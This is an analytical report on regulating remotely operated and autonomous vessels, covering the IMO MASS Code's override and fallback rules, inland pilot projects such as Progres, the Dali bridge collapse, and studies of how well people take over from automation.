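Rijkswaterstaat asked the Dutch research institute MARIN what would make such reductions safe. The resulting study, *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025), considers a hypothetical vessel with an empty wheelhouse. It assigns each of the boatmaster's tasks to an operator ashore and examines how that operator could fail. The 11 areas of risk it identifies include bad handovers between vessel and shore, missed obstacles and fire alarms that the operator cannot see.

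The most serious concern in the study is a complete loss of the data connection. The study concludes that a competent operator must remain in the wheelhouse unless the vessel can hold a safe position or track by itself after such a loss. It finds that crews could be smaller where tasks are simple or rare, but only on vessels with suitable equipment and fallback procedures. The study assumes that the boatmaster and the operator are both healthy, rested and free of competing duties. Real crews are not always in that condition, so the conclusion may be too lenient.

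The *Walcheren* keeps a qualified shipmaster on board and so appears to meet this standard, provided that the shipmaster stays near the controls. The *Novandi 2* is a harder case because it depends on whether a helmsman counts as a competent operator. Schipper and Hijdra found that boatmasters have formal certificates, but other crew members may lack the education to support remote operation. They recommend looking into a new qualification below that of boatmaster. Until one exists, each authority has to judge for itself whether a crew member is competent enough to be the only one left on board.

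Removing the last person on board raises further legal problems. Nzengu and colleagues found that the rules for their pallet barge, which had a crew of one, explicitly relied on people on board to handle emergencies and protect the environment as well as to navigate.

### Fixed rules, goals and sandboxes

Automated vessels currently depend on exemptions, so regulators still have to choose what kind of permanent rules to write. Orzechowski compares fixed rules with goals. A fixed rule prescribes the method, such as requiring a crew member to respond to an alarm every three minutes. Regulators could instead set a goal, such as having an alert person in the wheelhouse, and let the company show how it achieves this.

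Fixed rules take a lot of work for the regulator, which has to settle the details before the technology is on the market. Goals shift this burden to the companies, which must prove that their methods work. A cautious company may then do far more than necessary, while another may interpret the goal in its own favour.

Orzechowski prefers that regulators set goals when the outcome can be measured, with non-binding guidance where companies could not otherwise bear the cost. She prefers fixed rules for outcomes that can't be measured, and regulators can loosen these while they still lack information. She would therefore use fixed rules for accountability, certification, minimum equipment, data and enforcement, and goals for the performance and reliability of the technology. As evidence accumulates, regulators can turn more of the goals into fixed rules.

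The terms for *Progres* follow this division fairly closely. They are strict about who is responsible, what certificate the operator holds and what information the authorities receive, but for the technology they often set goals. The screens ashore must give a view equivalent to the one that ES-TRIN requires from a wheelhouse, and the operator must be able to hear the engine room and know about sounds around the vessel. For the sound requirements, the CCNR accepts in advance the use of a microphone in the engine room and a boatmaster who reports the other sounds. This is an example of what Orzechowski calls a hybrid, a binding goal with an approved way to meet it.

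The project's most important goal fits Orzechowski's scheme less well. The project is meant to confirm that remote operation is as safe as when only a boatmaster on board controls the vessel, but none of the 27 conditions sets an accident rate or any other threshold for this. When nobody can measure an outcome, her test calls for a fixed rule, and the CCNR has one: the boatmaster must stay on board. But this rule also limits what can be learned from the project. If the boatmaster corrects a remote operator's mistake, the voyage ends safely and provides little evidence of what would have happened without the correction. The evaluation reports need to count these interventions as well as accidents.

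Orzechowski treats such pilot projects as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under supervision with some freedom from the ordinary rules. The EU AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Sandboxes let regulators learn before they legislate, but she warns that countries may lower their safeguards to attract companies, and that different test conditions may lead to different rules.

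On the Rhine, states have little room to compete for business by lowering their standards, because they agree on the terms together and can all inspect the results. Elsewhere the terms differ: HGK could sail with one shipmaster in Flanders but needed a full crew on the German canals. Flanders did not necessarily lower its standards to win business, since Belgian authorities also have the most experience with remote operation. But such differences give companies a reason to start where the terms are easiest, which will put pressure on other countries to match them.

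Orzechowski argues against complete uniformity because countries that agree on common rules too early may lock in the wrong safety thresholds and stop local authorities from responding to local dangers. For traffic rules, she wants national systems that are compatible enough for a vessel to cross borders, perhaps through wider use of CEVNI, the United Nations' model traffic code for inland waterways. She also considers a single European court for inland navigation, but thinks it unlikely.

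Technical rules are closer to becoming uniform, but those for remote operation will have to wait. CESNI (2026) put the next edition, ES-TRIN 2027/1, on the agenda for adoption on 15 October 2026, and the CCNR expects it to apply from 1 January 2028. Its main changes concern track guidance, hydrogen storage and the transitional rules for older vessels.

In April 2026 CESNI set up a working group that will start work on remote operation in 2027. Under its mandate (CESNI, 2026), the group will draw on experience from existing projects to write requirements for equipment on board, and then requirements and recommendations for remote operation centres. Eight countries and three industry bodies belong to the group, which plans at most eight meeting days in two years for all its subjects. Its results are meant for ES-TRIN 2029/1. If that edition takes as long to enter into force as the 2027 edition,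 it will apply from January 2030, more than eight months after the exemptions for *Progres* expire.

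## Who can take control from a malfunctioning system?

Under the MASS Code, the master and the crew or remote operators on duty should always be able to take over from an autonomous system. Port authorities, traffic services and coastal states can give the ship orders, but somebody with access to the controls has to carry them out.

### The master and the people on duty

According to IMO, the master with overall responsibility for a MASS should be human in every mode of operation. Only one master should be responsible at any moment, but several can take turns during a voyage. On a conventional ship, the master stays responsible even while asleep. At a remote operations centre, masters could instead work in shifts and formally hand over command at the end of each one.

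The master may work ashore only if no crew or other persons are on board. At sea, this would rule out the arrangement on the Walloon barge *Novandi 2*, whose captains work ashore while helmsmen and sailors stay aboard.

Taken literally, the rule would require a crewless ship to have a master on board whenever it picks up a harbour pilot, a technician to repair a pump, or people rescued from the water. Yet the code's chapter on search and rescue seems to allow for survivors being alone on board, because it calls for a way for them to talk to the remote operations centre. Administrations will probably have to read "persons" more narrowly, at least in emergencies.

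Under the code, the master should also have "the means to intervene when necessary" and access to the ship's alerts at all times. An autonomous navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. The Company's safety procedures should preserve the master's overriding authority, which masters of conventional ships already have under the ISM Code.

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions and override it, so that an officer who sees a collision coming can act without first finding the master.

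*Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), proposes that the master and other "dedicated human operators" should be able to take control in an emergency until it is over. An earlier draft would have required them to operate the ship for the whole emergency. The paper proposes the weaker wording because the master may not be the one operating the ship. The change makes sense in a fire, when the software can keep steering while the master organises the firefighting, but it makes less sense if the software caused the emergency.

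A master may be responsible for a ship but lack the information, time, authority or means to intervene. The legal scholar da Luz calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. For example, a master ashore could be in charge of a ship whose camera pictures arrive too late to judge another vessel's course. The gap can also cause a problem under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which obliges flag states to make masters help people in danger. A master ashore cannot help if the ship has no equipment that works without a crew.

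### What an override has to do

The code defines an override as taking over control of functions "under autonomous or remote operation". The definition therefore covers taking control from a person ashore as well as from software.

Friedman asks whether remote operation needs people, or whether systems ashore could run a ship alone. The adopted definitions allow for software ashore, since remote operation only means operation from outside the ship. But they define a remote operator as a qualified person, and that person should be able to override the software ashore too.

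Under the technical requirement in the chapter on navigation, people should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be immediate, simple to operate, and independent of that system.

An override's independence from the navigation software matters most when that software fails. If the override is a button on the navigation program's own screen, it will stop working when the program freezes. A separate switch wired directly to the steering and engine controls would still work, although even a fully independent override cannot free a jammed rudder. IMO does not specify how far the separation must go, such as whether the override needs its own power supply, so the submitter and the flag administration have to settle this for each ship.

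The February 2026 draft required that people be able to override the system "at all times", but the adopted text omits these words. This may have been ordinary editing, since the words also disappeared from the provisions on changing the voyage plan. Elsewhere, the code expects crew and operators to be "always" able and prepared to take over, so a supplier would have only a weak argument that the override may be unavailable for short periods, such as during a restart.

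The word "immediately" describes how fast the override works. People need longer to understand what is happening, so the code separately calls for giving them "ample time" to do so. They may not have that time in a narrow channel with a ferry two minutes away.

### The crew override the navigation system

Suppose a container ship with a master and crew on board is crossing a bay at night under its autonomous navigation system. The system has misclassified a fishing boat as something harmless, and the ship is heading straight for it.

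Alerts about dangerous vessels should appear, with their cause, at the station that handles collision avoidance. In this case the system detects no danger and raises no alert, so the officer of the watch has to spot the boat by radar or by eye. The officer then operates the override, which stops the software from controlling the rudder and engine. The ship now needs another way to steer, because under the code it should be able to operate safely "by alternative means" if the navigation system fails. The officer steers away from the boat and tells the master.

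Once the boat is clear, someone has to decide whether to switch the system back on. Doing so changes the ship's mode of operation, and the concept of operations should include the criteria for it. The code does not specify what they should be after an override. A sensible rule would be that the master decides, and only after someone has found out why the system's assessment of the boat was wrong.

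### The crew override a remote operator

Now suppose an operator ashore is steering the same ship. The crew is on board, so the master is too. The video lags, and the operator starts a turn too late to clear a sandbank.

The master takes control on the bridge. The remote station has to lose control at the same moment, and displays on the bridge and ashore should show that the bridge has control. The remote operator can still watch, warn and advise.

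The master has final authority, so the operator has no authority to take control back. But navigation can also be controlled from the remote station, so on a literal reading of the override rule, the station's equipment should let the operator take control back. Under the code, there should be measures to prevent remote activation of machinery while people on board are working on it. The navigation chapter has no similar safeguard. A flag administration could require one, so that only the bridge can release control after an override on board.

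The CCNR's conditions for the barge *Progres* are clearer, because they put the boatmaster on board above the operator ashore.

The override only has to work from places with navigation controls, so a ship built without a bridge may have no override on board. If technicians come aboard for a voyage, a master should come with them and be able to intervene, which would require at least a portable set of controls.

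### One remote centre hands over to another

In the third case nobody is on board. The master and the operator both work at one centre, which loses power, and a second centre has to take over.

1. The power failure should trigger an alert, and the second centre has to learn of it.
2. The second centre must already have approval for that ship, whose record can describe the conditions for a transfer.
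3. The second centre receives all the necessary information, such as the voyage plan and active alarms. If the first centre is already dark, this information has to come from the ship.
4. Control moves to the second centre without a gap or an overlap, and the new location shows on board and ashore.
5. A master at the second centre takes command.

The fourth step is difficult because a centre without power can't release control. The ship's own equipment must then determine which centre's commands to accept. One solution is for the ship to recognise only one control station at a time and switch to the second centre after checking its identity. The code requires the result but doesn't specify the method. If the second centre is not ready, the ship enters a fallback state.

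The fifth step is difficult for a different reason: it takes time. An incoming master should be "fully familiar" with the ship and the centre, and aware of the current situation, before assuming responsibility. Until then, the first master remains responsible for a ship they cannot control, which is the clearest case of the capability gap. The second centre can shorten this period by training its masters on the ship beforehand.

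If the failed centre was running five ships, the second centre needs free stations and qualified people for all five at once. Under the code, a station that handles several ships should be able to pass the alerts for some of them to another station. The code doesn't set a minimum for spare capacity.

Da Luz argues that IMO's experience-building phase should test transfers between centres, poor connections and overrides under time pressure, instead of only counting voyages without accidents. Near misses and failed attempts to intervene may reveal more than routine voyages. This is a good proposal because a ship could sail for years without anyone needing its override.

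### Can two places be in control at once?

Under the transfer rules, control "cannot be exercised at multiple locations at the same time", but the override rule allows for several locations. The two rules are consistent if several locations can take control but only one has it at any moment. An override then moves control from one location to another.

Administrations should reject the narrower reading that, if only one place can exercise control at a time, only that place can override. Under this reading, the bridge could never take over from a remote operator. That would contradict the definition of an override, which includes functions under remote operation. IMO could remove the doubt in the mandatory code by referring to every location equipped to control navigation.

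The one-place rule makes sense only if it applies to each function separately. Otherwise it would prohibit controlling a ship's engines from shore while an officer steers from the bridge. IMO evidently expects such arrangements, because the code allows crew and remote operators to share watches, and the ship's record has space for the location of each function.

When two people disagree, the master decides, and the lines of authority between everyone else should also be clear. But these provisions do not determine whose command the rudder follows during the disagreement. If two stations can override each other, control could pass back and forth while the ship approaches a hazard.

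A fixed order of priority in the control system would prevent this. With people on board, the bridge should come first, because the master is there. With nobody on board, the master's station should come first, even if the operator works in a different centre. But a master who is mistaken, ill or acting under threat would also have priority, and an operator who saw the danger could only protest. An administration might therefore allow a second person to take over if the master stops responding, but not merely because that person disagrees with the master.

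### Cutting off a compromised centre

An intruder who gets into a remote operations centre could misuse its controls. The code therefore calls for early detection of security breaches and a separate mechanism for safely shutting down the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, or someone takes control from another location, possibly on the ship. Nobody should reconnect the centre until its security has been restored and checked.

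The ship's security plan should state where control will move if the ship is isolated from a compromised centre. The code doesn't name who orders the isolation. This choice matters because staff at the compromised centre may not notice the breach or may be unable to act. The isolation mechanism also needs protection, because anyone who could trigger it falsely could cut a ship off from an uncompromised centre.

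If the master works at the compromised centre, isolating it also removes the master's access. Command then has to pass to someone elsewhere, as in the power failure, but the new master can't trust information from the old centre.

### Authorities that can give orders but have no switch

The IMO classes ports, pilots and vessel traffic services (shore stations that monitor and organise traffic) as third parties, meaning that they deal with the ship but are not involved in operating it. The remote operations centre needs reliable communication with them, but no provision gives them access to the controls.

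Pilots normally only advise, but in the Panama Canal the pilot controls the ship's navigation. Even there, a pilot on a crewless ship would need either a set of controls or someone to carry out the helm orders.

A traffic service can inform and warn ships and, where national law allows, instruct them. Under SOLAS, a state can require ships to use the service only within its territorial sea. The service might tell a ship to stay out of a channel, but those in charge of the ship choose its course and speed. If nobody at the remote centre answers, the traffic service can warn other ships and ask for tugs. Port authorities can order a ship to move and, in many countries, require it to take a tug.

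Coastal states have stronger powers over a ship in serious trouble. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil. Two years later, states agreed on the Intervention Convention, which allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas after a maritime casualty if pollution poses a "grave and imminent danger" to its coast. The state must consult the flag state first, except in extreme urgency, and its measures must be proportionate. A later protocol extended the convention from oil to other harmful substances.

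"Casualty" covers incidents that threaten material damage to a ship or its cargo. That probably includes a loaded tanker drifting towards rocks after a software failure, but not a ship that is only steering erratically in open water. A state can usually act earlier in its own territorial waters, under national law. In Britain, one official, the Secretary of State's Representative, can direct the master, owner or salvors of a ship that threatens significant pollution. If directions are not enough, the official can have others take control of the ship.

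Taking control in this legal sense means putting people on board or attaching a towline, and it does not give the state the password to the navigation system. A crewless ship is harder to tow because nobody is on deck to receive the towline, so IMO wants every MASS to have emergency towing gear that works remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

Orders are also harder to enforce when the master is not aboard. Officials can board a conventional ship and speak to the master. If the master is in another country, a coastal state can send instructions but usually cannot enforce them against the master without help from that country's government.

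A tested emergency line to the remote centre, with a clear duty to answer it, would be safer than giving coastal states their own electronic override. An override would solve the problem, but a ship might pass a dozen states on one voyage, and each would hold a key that someone could steal or misuse.

### Can the manufacturer switch a system off?

A manufacturer might want to disable a navigation system because it has discovered a dangerous fault or because the owner has stopped paying. Many suppliers of industrial software can access their products over the internet, so disabling the system remotely may be technically easy.

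The MASS Code does not give manufacturers the right to take control from a malfunctioning system. Developers should have procedures that make them accountable for their software. Qualified people may monitor and correct faults remotely if they are authorised, but maintenance should not cause unsafe events. If a supplier can operate a ship's functions from its own office, that office arguably meets the definition of a remote operations centre and needs a certificate. It is less clear whether switching a function off counts as operating it.

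The right to suspend the software would have to come from a contract, such as the software licence or a service agreement. BIMCO's *AUTOSHIPMAN now available* (2024) describes a standard contract for outside managers of remotely controlled or fully autonomous ships. The contract sets out the manager's services and responsibilities, and lets a ship change its mode of operation during a voyage. The owner still needs to agree separately with the software supplier on who may suspend the software, and when.

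Without such consent, disabling a ship's system could be a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer's operation, whether intentionally or recklessly. Even with consent, SOLAS would limit what the supplier could do. It forbids the owner, the Company "or any other person" to stop the master from carrying out a decision they consider necessary for safety. Cutting off the navigation system while the master was using it to avoid a collision would be hard to defend.

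The contract should therefore separate payment disputes from safety faults. The supplier can wait until the ship is in port to deal with an unpaid bill. For a dangerous fault, the supplier should warn the master and the Company, who can then choose a safe moment to stop using the system. If they refuse to stop, the flag administration can withdraw the ship's certificate. This ends the ship's permission to operate under the code, though it too has no direct effect on the controls.

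### How strong should human control be?

Seafarers' organisations have pressed for a strong human role. Germany's draft submission *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) lists three of them as co-sponsors: the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the seafarers' union federation ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body. The co-sponsors also include the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom.

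Under the adopted code, as in the draft, the master must be on board whenever anyone else is. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires, and they cannot take on tasks that are unsafe to do from shore.

The co-sponsors were also wary of letting one master command several ships at once. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle without agreeing on the conditions. The draft proposed leaving the matter to the experience-building phase. The adopted code allows only one master per ship at a time, but does not expressly limit a master to one ship. A company could take this as permission, but it would then have to explain how one master could take control in two emergencies at once. Until there is evidence on this, administrations should insist on one ship per master.

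Industry bodies worry more about rules that keep people on board without a good reason. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* (2026) reports that a 2017 review found 191 of the association's own resolutions required someone on board. Many concerned routine matters such as machinery and surveys. The classification societies have since agreed to try to avoid new obstacles and to consider reducing old ones when they amend a resolution. BIMCO's *Autonomous Ships* supports using autonomous ships in international trade, but stresses the human element and the new skills seafarers will need. The classification society DNV welcomes the code's flexibility. Its *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* calls the code an "enabler" because it sets outcomes and leaves the technical solutions open.

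The objectives of IMO's code include both avoiding unintended barriers to new technology and requiring human oversight. These aims conflict most over ships with small crews. If a company wants to keep two technicians on board and move command ashore, the rule on the master's presence removes much of the saving. The seafarers' organizations have the better argument in this case, because a master ashore does not share the danger and may not see it. The case for removing old barriers is stronger for a ship with nobody on board.

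The two sides disagree less about the override itself. IACS considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships, because without them nobody can properly define the tests a system has to pass. The override needs clear requirements too, because a surveyor can check that a switch exists but can't judge whether it is independent enough and fast enough without an agreed standard.

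## What should the vessel do if nobody can take control in time?

If nobody can take control in time, the ship should enter a fallback state its designers defined, such as holding position or lying at anchor. No fallback state is safe everywhere. A car can often stop at the roadside and stay there, but a ship keeps moving after its engine stops, first under its own momentum and then with the wind and current.

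### From normal operation to an unsafe state

Suppose an operator ashore steers a crewless container ship along a coast, using live video sent over a mobile network. The ship also has a slower satellite connection. As long as the ship stays within its operational envelope, it is in normal operation under the MASS Code.

The mobile network drops out, and the satellite connection can't carry enough video. The video system is now outside its design domain. However, the ship is only in a degraded state, because its approval lets the operator continue at reduced speed using radar and position data, which need much less bandwidth.

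Then the satellite connection fails too. Nobody can steer the ship, and it is not approved to navigate by itself, so it enters its fallback state. It slows down and holds its position with thrusters, which are propellers that can push it sideways.

If the wind becomes too strong for the thrusters, the fallback state no longer works and a contingency plan applies, such as dropping the anchor and sending for tugs.

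All of these steps are meant to prevent an unsafe state, in which the ship is outside its envelope, is not in a fallback state and could directly cause an accident. The contingency plan comes so late in the sequence that the ship may already be in an unsafe state when the plan starts. The plan then has to get the ship out of that state.

IMO expects the fallback to protect people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea until the ship returns to normal operation. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. It should also alert them if it needs to enter a fallback state but can't, or if a critical system is about to leave its design domain. An early alert is especially valuable because once the connection fails, the ship can't notify the shore. The operators will know they have lost contact, but not whether the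 fallback has worked.

The provision on notice does not mention nearby ships. Under the collision regulations, a ship that is unable to manoeuvre shows two red lights at night, and others must keep out of its way. A ship that holds its position on purpose can still manoeuvre, so it may not be entitled to show these lights. The crew of an approaching ferry might therefore be unable to tell that the ship ahead has lost contact with its operator. The code also gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

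### How far a vessel travels in the meantime

At 12 knots a ship moves about 6.2 metres a second, so if the operator takes 60 seconds to respond, the ship covers about 370 metres before anyone begins to slow it down.

Stopping takes much longer. IMO's *Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) limit how far a ship may travel before stopping in a test with the engine running full astern. According to Wärtsilä, a maker of ship engines and equipment, the ship should stop within 15 ship lengths, or 3,000 metres for a 200-metre ship, though flag administrations may adjust this for large ships. Many ships stop sooner, especially from a moderate speed like 12 knots, but the test assumes a working engine.

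The Fort McHenry Channel, which ships use to leave Baltimore, is 700 feet (213 metres) wide. The ship travels farther than that during the 60-second delay alone. If it is heading straight down the channel, it may still have room. But if its course is 17 degrees off, it moves about 108 metres sideways in that time, enough to take it from the centre line to the edge.

The *Dali*, a conventional container ship, had this problem in March 2024. It lost power about 0.6 miles from Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge while moving at 9.0 knots, according to gCaptain's *NTSB preliminary report on Baltimore bridge collapse released*. Without propulsion or steering, it began to swing towards a bridge pier. The pier was only 200 feet outside the channel, according to the US accident investigators' final report, NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025). The ship hit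 the pier about four minutes after losing power, still moving at about 6.5 knots (Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Loose wire caused Dali's deadly bridge strike* (2025)). The bridge collapsed, and six road workers died.

A barge approaching a lock at 18 km/h covers 300 metres in a minute. If the system fails 300 metres from the gate and nobody reacts for a minute, the barge hits the gate at close to full speed. Skippers normally slow down well before a lock, but even at 5 km/h a barge covers 83 metres in a minute. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds. At 18 km/h, a barge travels more than 100 metres in that time. An automatic fallback therefore has to start while the operator is still working out what has happened.

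### Where each fallback is dangerous

The record attached to a ship's safety certificate should list the conditions for entering each fallback state and any order in which the ship tries them. The options can change during a voyage, because a fallback that works well at sea may be a bad choice in a harbour.

Slowing down gives everyone more time, but a rudder works poorly without water flowing past it, so a slow ship in a strong crosswind may drift out of a channel it could have followed at normal speed. The ship could also be hit from behind. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) warns of this danger for remotely driven cars that brake automatically after losing their connection, and a ship following in a narrow channel needs far more room to stop than a car does.

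Holding position requires thrusters, power and a reliable position fix, and many cargo ships have only a bow thruster, which is meant for docking. The crew of the *Dali* tried their ship's bow thruster, but an investigator quoted by The Banner (2024) said it "was not effective". Even a ship that can hold its position should not do so in the middle of a busy shipping lane. Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping to wait for a human is sometimes impossible and can increase the danger.

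An anchor works without the main engine, but only in water shallow enough for its chain and on a seabed where it can grip. It can also damage cables and pipelines, and an anchored ship may swing across the channel. An anchor dropped at speed may not stop a large ship in time, as happened with the *Dali*.

Continuing to a safe area avoids blocking traffic, but the ship needs a route and working propulsion, steering and sensors. The navigation system should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, so the master should approve the escape routes before departure.

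Handing over to another remote operations centre helps if the first centre has failed, but it does not fix a jammed rudder, and the new master needs time to understand the situation.

Leaving a fallback state can also be risky. *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes how a car that has stopped in a traffic lane can confuse other drivers if it starts again when they expect it to stay still. Similarly, a ship that weighs anchor as soon as its connection returns could surprise the crew of a passing ship. The MASS Code requires a predefined recovery procedure, but does not expressly require a person to approve the recovery. Administrations should add that requirement, because there is usually time to get approval once the ship is in a fallback state.

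### Lost connections and backup power

Under the code, a single failure should not reduce the capacity of the communications system. If capacity does fall, the system should send the most important data first. The ship and the centre should monitor the connection against agreed requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.

IMO does not specify how many seconds without a signal count as a lost connection. A very short limit would make the ship slow down at every brief dropout, but every ten seconds added to the limit lets a ship at 12 knots travel another 62 metres without supervision. The limit should therefore be shorter in a harbour than on the open sea. The code allows this because it calls for separate connectivity requirements for each phase of the voyage.

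*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes how a system cut off from its remote operator may pause a docking and cause congestion, or keep rigidly to its schedule despite worsening weather. The paper proposes AI that can take over temporarily, adapt the plan and signal how uncertain it is. This could work better than a fixed response, but a flag administration would find it harder to test, and the code calls for predefined fallbacks.

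If a security incident cuts communications, the ship should be able to stay in its fallback state until a secure connection returns. The code sets no maximum time for this. The ship's power supply should be able to maintain the fallback state, and essential systems must also keep running in an emergency for the periods set by SOLAS, which is 18 hours for most emergency services on a cargo ship. But emergency power mainly supplies lights, radios and alarms, and would not normally run thrusters strong enough to hold a large ship in place.

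Offshore vessels that hold their position with thrusters have a similar problem. DNV GL's *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems* focuses on the "time required to safely terminate" such work, particularly on vessels that rely partly on batteries. By the same reasoning, a crewless cargo ship's reserve power should last until the ship has anchored, reached shelter or been taken in tow, which could take much longer than the operator takes to respond.

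Under the code, it should be possible to activate anchors "autonomously or remotely" during fallback states and emergencies. Read literally, this allows a ship whose anchor works only by remote command, but that ship could not anchor after losing its connection. An administration should require autonomous anchoring wherever the anchor is the fallback for a lost connection.

### Tests of fallback manoeuvres

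Christensen and colleagues tested whether AI could choose a fallback manoeuvre while a ship waits for its operator. Their system finds the open water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths on it. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then chooses either a path or the option to hold position. The vessel also holds position if the model gives no valid answer.

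The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real pictures. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path farthest to starboard.

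In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute at one knot, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The team also made five runs on the water with a small research vessel, raising the alert by hand. The model took about 30 seconds to choose, and an operator ashore then took over with a joystick.

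Understanding a scene seems to help, but with only 40 scenes the advantage over simple rules is uncertain. The judges still found almost a third of the choices unacceptable, which is too many for a ship's last safeguard. The vessel also started from rest in a sheltered harbour, whereas a ship at 12 knots would travel about 185 metres in the 30 seconds the model took to answer. One faster model answered in under seven seconds and chose acceptably in 60% of scenes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be faster and choose better.

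*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a simpler design with two processors. The main one runs the sophisticated navigation software, and the backup monitors it. If the main processor sends data too slowly or issues a dangerous command, the backup cuts its power, steers the vessel to the nearest safe point and notifies the control station. The backup's simpler software should be easier to check. But a backup that uses the same sensors could make the same mistake, and a false alarm could cause it to shut down a working system.

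DNV has had rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships since January 2025. Ships with class notations under these rules should be able to respond to abnormal events, according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, points out in *MASS Momentum* that ordinary trials can't cover every such event and recommends simulation for rare and dangerous situations.

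### When several things fail at once

A predefined response works best for failures that its designers expected. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a crewless ship loses its connection and correctly switches to autonomous operation. Its collision-avoidance system then fails, and the ship hits a crewed vessel and kills several people. Each failure might have been manageable alone, but autonomous operation relied on the collision-avoidance system.

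IMO requires several independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher. The risk assessment should consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Depending on its results, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time.

These provisions can't make designers foresee every combination, but independent layers reduce the need to. An anchor that can drop without the ship's main power will work whether a loose wire or a cyberattack caused the blackout. Separating the main and backup controls also helps. Under the code, a fire in one compartment directly linked to the ship's control should leave the ship either under control or in a fallback state, which would be hard to achieve if both sets of controls were in the same room.

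The *Dali* shows how systems that look separate can depend on each other. According to the NTSB, a loose wire caused the first blackout. The main engine then shut down because its cooling pump had lost power. The generators relied on a fuel pump that used the same electrical supply and did not restart automatically, so a second blackout followed. The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect instead of the required 45.

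The first blackout also lasted 58 seconds because the circuit breakers were set to manual, when automatic mode would have restored power within 10. At 9 knots, a ship travels about 220 metres in the extra 48 seconds. The crew closed the breakers by hand, and the investigators judged their response timely. On a crewless ship with the same settings, the power would have stayed off unless someone ashore could close the breakers remotely.

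Surveyors should test fallbacks by cutting power to the whole ship, as well as by switching off one device at a time. A blackout test would reveal a pump that doesn't restart, even if nobody had listed it as a hazard.

A contingency plan should also include a warning to people in the ship's path. About a minute after the *Dali* lost power, its pilot had a dispatcher ashore arrange to close the bridge. Police cleared the traffic about 48 seconds before the ship hit the bridge, which prevented more deaths, but nobody warned the road workers. A crewless ship that has lost its connection has no pilot to make that call, so it needs to broadcast a warning automatically.

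## How well do people take over from automation?

People can take over from an automated ship, but they do it less well when they have little time, are watching several ships or have no help choosing a response. Almost all the evidence comes from simulators and questionnaires. How well people take over matters because the MASS Code relies on them being ready to do so, and a fallback state often only gives them time to act.

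### Takeovers in the simulator

The broadest experiment so far is a Norwegian study, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024), in which 32 people supervised simulated vessels and had to intervene twice. The first intervention was a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to the operator. The second was a takeover, in which the operator had to notice the event and take control without a prompt.

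The researchers varied five conditions. Participants were either gamers or navigators. They monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one or three vessels, and had a critical window of 20 or 60 seconds. Some had a decision support system, software that helps the operator choose what to do.

People performed worse with three vessels, with little time and without decision support. How long they spent monitoring affected their boredom but had little effect on their performance. Gamers did no better or worse than navigators.

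Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. This design is efficient for comparing, say, everyone who had one vessel with everyone who had three, but much less useful for studying combinations of conditions. A regulator might want to know whether decision support can compensate for having three vessels and only 20 seconds, but an even split would put only four people in that group. The takeover also always came second, so the participants had just dealt with one emergency and were probably more alert than on an ordinary watch.

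In Japan, Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025, *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency collision*) studied how an officer on board responds when the automation suddenly hands over control. The participants were students, officers and captains, who had to avoid another vessel. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so they knew nothing about the traffic beforehand.

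Among those who avoided a collision, the students and officers responded relatively quickly. They judged they had too little time to understand the situation, so they first tried to gain time and distance. The captains took longer because they gathered information before acting.

Both approaches worked, so a faster response is not necessarily better. An early turn can gain time, but it can also put the ship in the path of a vessel the officer hasn't seen. A companion paper, *Characteristics of Actions Taken by Navigators in Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025), found that students gathered too little information before they acted. A rule that set only a maximum response time could therefore encourage officers to act before they know enough about the situation.

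### How much time is "ample"?

Under the code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take control. IMO does not specify how much time is ample. It defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. By this definition, an operator who has only found the other ship on the radar does not yet have situational awareness.

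In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) looked to existing practice to put a number on the time budget. They surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. This resembles taking over from automation because, from the captain's perspective, the ship has in effect been running itself until the call.

The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. Their estimates had practically no correlation with their experience. For their most stressful call, they remembered taking 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available.

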